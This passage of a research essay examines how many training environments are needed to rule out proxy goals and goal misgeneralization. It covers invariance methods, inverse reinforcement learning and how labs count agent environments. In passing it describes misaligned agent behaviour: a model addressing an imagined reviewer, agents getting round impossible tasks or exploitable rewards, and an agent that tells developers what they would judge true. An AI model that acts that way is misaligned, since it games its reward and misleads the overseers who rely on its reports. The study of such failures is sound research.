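With no levels that distinguished the proxy objective from the intended one, the main editing method failed because its edits could not create any. A version whose edits could create them prevented misgeneralization even when it started with none. The number of levels mattered less than whether training could reach ones that distinguished the two objectives.

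### Invariance methods for reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues apply invariance directly to block MDPs. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of sequential decisions. In a block MDP, the agent's observations can differ between environments, but the hidden states, their dynamics and the reward are the same. For instance, a dishwashing robot might work in kitchens with different wallpaper. For linear problems with measured variables, their method uses invariant causal prediction to find the causes of the reward, then finds the causes of those causes, and repeats this until it finds no new ones.

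The paper takes its conditions for success from Peters and colleagues and does not derive its own count. It also assumes that each environment intervenes on a single variable, which rules out intervening on all the variables at once. The remaining conditions require a separate intervention on every variable other than the target, so the number of environments needed again grows linearly with the number of variables.

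These conditions conflict with another assumption in the paper. To keep the hidden dynamics the same, Zhang and colleagues allow interventions only on variables that do not influence the reward, directly or indirectly. If the agent's actions don't depend on those variables either, the reward has the same distribution in every environment. The empty subset then passes the invariance test, and the method returns no variables, however many environments there are. Zhang and colleagues note that the method can still find the right variables when interventions change the causes, but the dynamics are then no longer shared. Their linear experiment changes the noise in all three variables, including the two that the method should keep.

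They also prove that the method can fail with too few interventions. Keeping a variable that never changes in training does no harm during training, but the resulting model can fail once the variable starts to vary.

For nonlinear problems, the method trains networks to separate the shared state from the features specific to each environment. In one experiment, the training data included a spurious copy of a state variable, multiplied by 1 in one environment and by 2 in the other. The test environment multiplied it by 3. The method generalized much better than ordinary training and IRM. As in Colored MNIST, there was only one shortcut, and its strength varied.

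Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, adapt the IRM constraint by looking for features such that one policy built on them is optimal in every training environment. They leave guarantees for new environments to future work, so they don't prove how many training environments are needed either. In one experiment, agents had to use a key to open a door, and the 48 training levels were split between red and green keys. In tests with grey keys, the invariant method averaged a reward of 0.85, compared with 0.80 for ordinary training, and its results varied less between runs.

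Sonar and colleagues also varied the number of environments in a linear control problem. The controller observed a state of 20 numbers along with 1,000 distractors, which mixed the same 20 numbers differently in each environment. The table gives the average cost in a new environment. A controller that observes only the state has a cost of 32.1.

| Training environments | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
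| Ordinary gradient descent | 97.7 | 90.0 | 82.6 | 78.6 | 68.8 |
| Invariant policy optimization | 78.8 | 64.8 | 57.7 | 52.3 | 43.2 |

We can work out the exact count for this problem, although the paper does not. The controller has 1,020 weights for each action. Each environment gives 20 equations, because an optimal controller must respond correctly to each of the 20 state numbers. For typical mixtures, forcing the weights on the distractors to zero therefore takes 51 environments.

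The count is the same for both methods. A controller that ignores the distractors is optimal in every environment, so any controller with the lowest total cost must be optimal in every one. Ten environments give only 200 equations, and many controllers that use the distractors satisfy all of them. The invariant method's advantage must therefore come from which controller training reaches, not from a lower count.

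### From the linear threshold to proxies

When the reward is exact and the agent can see everything relevant, a proxy can at best tie with the intended goal. Training in fewer environments than there are spurious features may then fail to rule out a proxy, but that doesn't mean the agent will learn one. A conclusion similar to that stronger claim does hold for IRM in the Gaussian model, where spurious features lower the training risk.

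Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy that agrees with the intended goal in training but not later. These conditions are not sufficient, because the outcome also depends on which goals the network and training algorithm favour. The researchers expect proxies to be more likely when they are simpler or provide more frequent feedback.

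In one maze experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem in 89% of cases, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found the opposite tendency in mazes with crosses, rings and other coloured shapes, where agents generalized more by shape than by colour.

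Brown and Young also trained agents on two goals, one after the other. The first goal often persisted after training on the second, and when the two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could significantly change the agent's final preferences. Both orders use the same tasks, so the number of environments can't predict this difference.

Enough environments rule out proxies only within the class of models that the theorem covers. A count proved for linear models does not exclude a nonlinear policy that, like the ball predictor, pursues the intended goal in levels like those in training and a proxy elsewhere. For example, when the coins were spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, an agent that collected coins only in that region and otherwise ran to the end would have earned the full training reward. The trained agent instead collected coins everywhere, so training does not always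 select the worst policy that fits the training levels.

Some proxies survive in any number of environments because the available feedback can't distinguish them from the intended goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that should honestly report its beliefs about things its developers can't observe. If the developers' judgements are correct in training, an agent that gives whatever answer they would judge to be true earns the same reward as an honest one, and adding more environments with correct judgements would not separate the two goals. The paper proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, though this result does not show that dishonest agents are likely.

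### Inferring a goal from behaviour

No published theorem appears to give the number of environments needed to prevent a trained agent from acquiring a proxy goal. The closest counts come from inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers an agent's reward from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that an observer who can choose how actions change the state needs only a logarithmic number of environments to recover the reward as fully as behaviour allows. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that two suitably different environments determine the reward up to a constant if the agent also gets a bonus for varying its actions.

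These counts are low because the observer assumes the agent already has a fixed reward and acts optimally for it. They don't show which reward an agent will acquire from training, but they could help someone check an agent afterwards. Even then, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that no number of observed experts is enough to identify the reward if the state includes variables that the experts' actions can't affect. For example, an agent that can't influence the weather behaves the same whether or not its reward includes a bonus for sunshine.

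The assumption of a fixed reward may be roughly right for some simple agents. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score and used the scores to predict which of two objects the agent would reach more often. The predictions were correct for about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores.

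## Are the required numbers out of reach when there are very many possible proxies?

A large collection of photographs, documents or software tasks may contain thousands of features that predict the target. Labelled environments are much scarcer; a hospital chain, for example, might supply a few dozen. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect high-dimensional data to have far more spurious dimensions than invariant ones, and fewer environments than either. They call $E > d_s$ "perhaps unlikely". Chen and colleagues call IRM's linear requirement "prohibitive for realistic applications".

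Suppose there are 1,000 spurious dimensions and 50 environments. By the formula $d_s + 1 - E$, a linear featurizer can keep 951 spurious dimensions and still satisfy the IRM constraint. The final classifier uses only one weighted sum of them, so the damage depends on how well that sum predicts the label. The following calculation, which is not from the paper, estimates this for the Gaussian model.

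Give every spurious feature a noise variance of 1, and draw each entry of each environment's spurious mean independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $v$. The strongest weighted sum that satisfies the constraint then has a squared separation of about

$$\frac{v\,(d_s + 1 - E)}{E}$$

With $v = 0.1$, a classifier that uses one spurious feature of typical strength misclassifies about 38% of cases. The best sum has a squared separation of $0.1 \times 951/50 \approx 1.9$, so a classifier that uses it misclassifies only 8.4%, compared with 15.9% for an invariant feature with a separation of 1. The table shows results for a classifier that uses both the sum and this invariant feature. In the last column, the spurious mean in a new environment is exactly the reverse of the mean in a training environment.

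| Training environments | Surviving spurious dimensions | Error in training | Error after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 951 | 4.4% | 70% |
| 100 | 901 | 8.4% | 47% |
| 500 | 501 | 14.7% | 19.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Fifty environments are far too few here. Half the required number prevents most of the damage from this particular reversal, but a larger shift in the remaining direction could still push the error towards 100%.

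### How many spurious dimensions really count?

The calculation assumes that all 1,000 dimensions change independently, but many change together, as the coloured pixels did in Colored MNIST. The effective spurious dimension is the number of independent directions in which the relation between the spurious features and the target can change across all possible environments. In the Gaussian model with equal variances, this is the dimension of the space spanned by the possible spurious means. If that dimension is five, six environments whose spurious means vary freely within the space are enough, however many pixels or words the inputs contain.

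A developer can partly check whether the effective dimension is small by comparing class averages between environments. Fifty environments provide at most 49 independent differences. If these differences lie in only five directions, the effective dimension is probably small for environments of that kind. If they span 49 directions, the effective dimension could be 49 or much larger, such as 1,000.

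This check counts only the directions that varied in training, so it can't reveal one that stayed fixed but will change later. *LegoEnv* (2026) builds practice environments for tool-using language models from reusable modules. Every request in its training data requires at least one write, meaning a change to stored data, so nothing rewards the model for declining a request. After supervised training on this data, two models scored five to eight points lower on a test of whether they refrain from calling tools when none is relevant.

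### More information from each environment

Fifty environments would be enough for the methods that compare covariances, if their assumptions hold. With 1,000 spurious dimensions, ISR-Cov can work with two environments, and iterative feature matching needs 27 by the earlier count.

These methods also need more data from each environment. Suppose there are 1,000 spurious features and 10 invariant ones, and ISR-Cov has 400 examples of a class from each of two environments. Each estimated covariance matrix then has a rank of at most 399, so their difference has a rank of at most 798. At least 212 of the 1,010 directions therefore look invariant, although only 10 are.

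Having many classes can also reduce the required number of environments. With 21 classes whose averages shift independently, the multi-class method of Wang and colleagues needs only 49 environments for 1,000 spurious dimensions.

### Designed environments

So far, the environments have been ones that a developer finds, such as existing hospitals. A developer who builds a simulator can choose what varies. Suppose the developer sets 1,000 yes-or-no attributes by coin toss, independently of the target and the invariant features. Then no attribute or combination of attributes predicts the target, even nonlinearly. One dataset breaks all 1,000 correlations, so ordinary training needs only one environment.

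Small correlations still arise by chance. With 100,000 examples, a linear regression on the 1,000 attributes would explain about 1% of the target's variance in the training data. Randomizing an attribute also removes only the benefit of using it, so a classifier may still give it a little harmless weight in training, as in the earlier example with the shape and background bits.

Developers of language-model agents already use designed variation. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes training with many harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools) to reduce overfitting to any one harness. *ENVS* (2026) adds popups, overlays and shifts of focus to desktop tasks.

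But developers can randomize only the attributes they can name and control. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one that the company noticed only after it had affected training. During reinforcement learning, a model began writing notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a habit it had picked up in environments whose prompts did include one. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

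Developers also keep some attributes fixed on purpose. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a finance environment that provides the same tools in fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and evaluation. This avoids mismatches between stages, but the evaluation then can't show whether the agent depends on those particular tools. In other cases, training predates a new use. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, most of the alignment training for Claude 4 consisted of chats without tools. That had been enough for models used mainly in chat, but not for agents that use tools.

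Even attributes that developers can name may be impossible to vary independently. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen et al., 2026) reports that a training task is compatible with only 9 to 41 environments on average. For example, a shopping task can't run in an environment that offers only a Python interpreter, so some correlation between tasks and tools will remain.

Developers can also build environments from observed failures. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek collects failure cases from its employees and reconstructs the tools, user behaviour and conditions involved. This can expose a proxy that nobody had thought of, but only after it has caused a failure that someone noticed.

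### Inferring environments from pooled data

Many datasets have no environment labels. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that a learner can't reconstruct the labels it needs from the inputs and targets alone. Their example pools two equally large environments with two input bits. In the pooled data, $X_1$ matches the label in 75% of cases and $X_2$ in 85%. Two explanations fit:

- $X_1$ is invariant and matches in 75% of cases everywhere, while $X_2$ matches in 80% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other.
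- $X_2$ is invariant and matches in 85% of cases everywhere, while $X_1$ matches in 80% of cases in one environment and 70% in the other.

Both produce exactly the same pooled distribution, so no amount of pooled data can show which bit to keep.

Some methods rely on a guess about which features are spurious. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) trains an ordinary model first and uses its predictions to divide the data into environments. This works if the first model relies mainly on the spurious feature. On Colored MNIST, EIIL reached 67.2% test accuracy, about the same as the 66.4% for IRM with the true environment labels. Lin and colleagues built a version in which colour was invariant and digit shape was spurious. EIIL's accuracy fell to 17.8%, while IRM reached 84.7% and ERM 80.1%.

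ZIN, Lin and colleagues' method, uses side information such as the date or location of each example. It divides the data into groups using only this information, choosing the division that makes the predictor's features look least invariant. The predictor must then do well despite that choice. For ZIN to identify the invariant features, the side information must add nothing about the target once those features are known. For every spurious feature, there must also be some division that changes its relation to the target. Lin and colleagues prove that both conditions are necessary in their setting, where the method selects among separate features. They extend the guarantee to linear features but not to general nonlinear ones.

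In one test, the method predicted whether people in photographs were smiling, and smiling was correlated with gender in the training data. With one annotated attribute as side information, its worst test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as for ERM. This rose to 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% using the gender labels. The number of groups made little difference, so accuracy depended on how informative the side information was. Side information can recover variation hidden by pooling only if the data contains that variation.

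### What laboratories count as an environment

Reports on agent training give environment counts that seem far above any linear threshold. The table uses figures from *RLVE* (2025), DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Zhipu AI's *GLM-5* (2026) and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026).

| Report | Number | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| *RLVE* | 400 | Types of problem with automatic checking, such as multiplication or sorting |
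| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 1,827 | Artificial environments for general agent tasks, with 4,417 tasks in total |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 50,275 | Search tasks that use real search tools |
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | about 30,000 | Coding queries with a working execution environment |
| *GLM-5* | over 10,000 | Software environments from thousands of code repositories in nine programming languages |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | 21 | Environments covering broad areas such as mathematics, safety and chat |

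These numbers aren't comparable, because the reports use "environment" for different things. In the theory, one coding task is closer to a single example, and thousands of tasks from the same source can form one environment, as the CoinRun levels did. Developers can also add tasks without adding environments. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes inserting bugs into existing codebases to create new tasks.

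Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, similarly distinguish new tasks, which change the goal, constraints, starting point or test of success, from new environments, which change how actions lead to observations and feedback. Two environments count as different only if some way of acting in them produces different observable results. This definition rules out duplicates, but a spurious feature can still have the same relation to the reward in two environments that differ in many ways.

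He and colleagues measured how much different kinds of variety help. They modelled the loss, defined as the negative logarithm of the success rate, as a floor plus an excess that shrinks as variety grows. From their exponents, doubling each kind of variety reduces the excess by the following amounts:

- about 5% for content, such as new issues in the same code repository
- about 18% for structure, such as different tools or ways of checking the result
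- about 26% for worlds, such as new repositories, apps or websites

The 128 software-engineering environments came from only 11 repositories, so they count as at most 11 environments for a proxy that changes only between repositories. The experiments measured success on held-out tasks, so they don't show how many environments it takes to rule out proxies.

Other results show that the variety and quality of environments can matter as well as their number. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic* (2026), training on 20,000 problems of four kinds generalized better outside coding than training on 20,000 of one kind. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), filtering an existing set of environments for quality left about 30% of them. Training on this subset produced gains 106% larger on one benchmark and 30% larger on another than training on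 the full set.

*EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns because performance rose more from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85. It suggests that the later environments overlapped more with earlier ones. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so a smaller gain is expected even without overlap.

Filtering can also make an attribute constant across a large collection. DeepSeek kept a coding environment only if a known fix made at least one failing test pass, and kept an artificial general task only if its model solved it at least once in 100 attempts. Every task that passed these filters therefore has a solution. An agent might learn always to produce a solution and never to report that none exists, and all these environments together are no better than one at ruling out this proxy. Anthropic advises outside evaluators to check that each challenge is solvable,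 because agents often look for other ways to complete an impossible one, but it doesn't attribute this behaviour to filtered training tasks.

Adding environments can also add errors. Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production training for problems including exploitable rewards, broken tasks and misconfiguration. The theoretical counts assume that the intended feature has the same relation to the target in every environment. If a faulty reward breaks this relation in one environment, an exact invariance test rejects the intended feature. If each of 50 environments independently had a 10% chance of such a fault, the chance that none had one would be about 0.5%. Many of the problems Anthropic found might not break the relation, but a larger collection still needs more checking.

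### Which versions of the claim hold

For IRM with a linear featurizer, the required number is out of reach if thousands of spurious features vary independently and the developer has only a few dozen found environments. This is not true of every method. If the spurious features vary in only a few directions, or their covariances change in the right way, a few dozen environments can be enough. Designed randomization can handle thousands of known attributes with one dataset.

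Collecting a thousand environments is also possible, since *GLM-5* reports ten times as many. It is unclear how many independent shifts they contain, and counts of tasks or repositories don't measure this. Even thousands of independent shifts may not rule out an unrestricted nonlinear predictor that uses spurious features outside the training region.

The pessimistic claim is strongest for a proxy that agrees with the intended goal in every training environment and that no developer has thought to vary. The number of possible proxies doesn't matter in that case, because more environments of the same kind add no evidence against that proxy.
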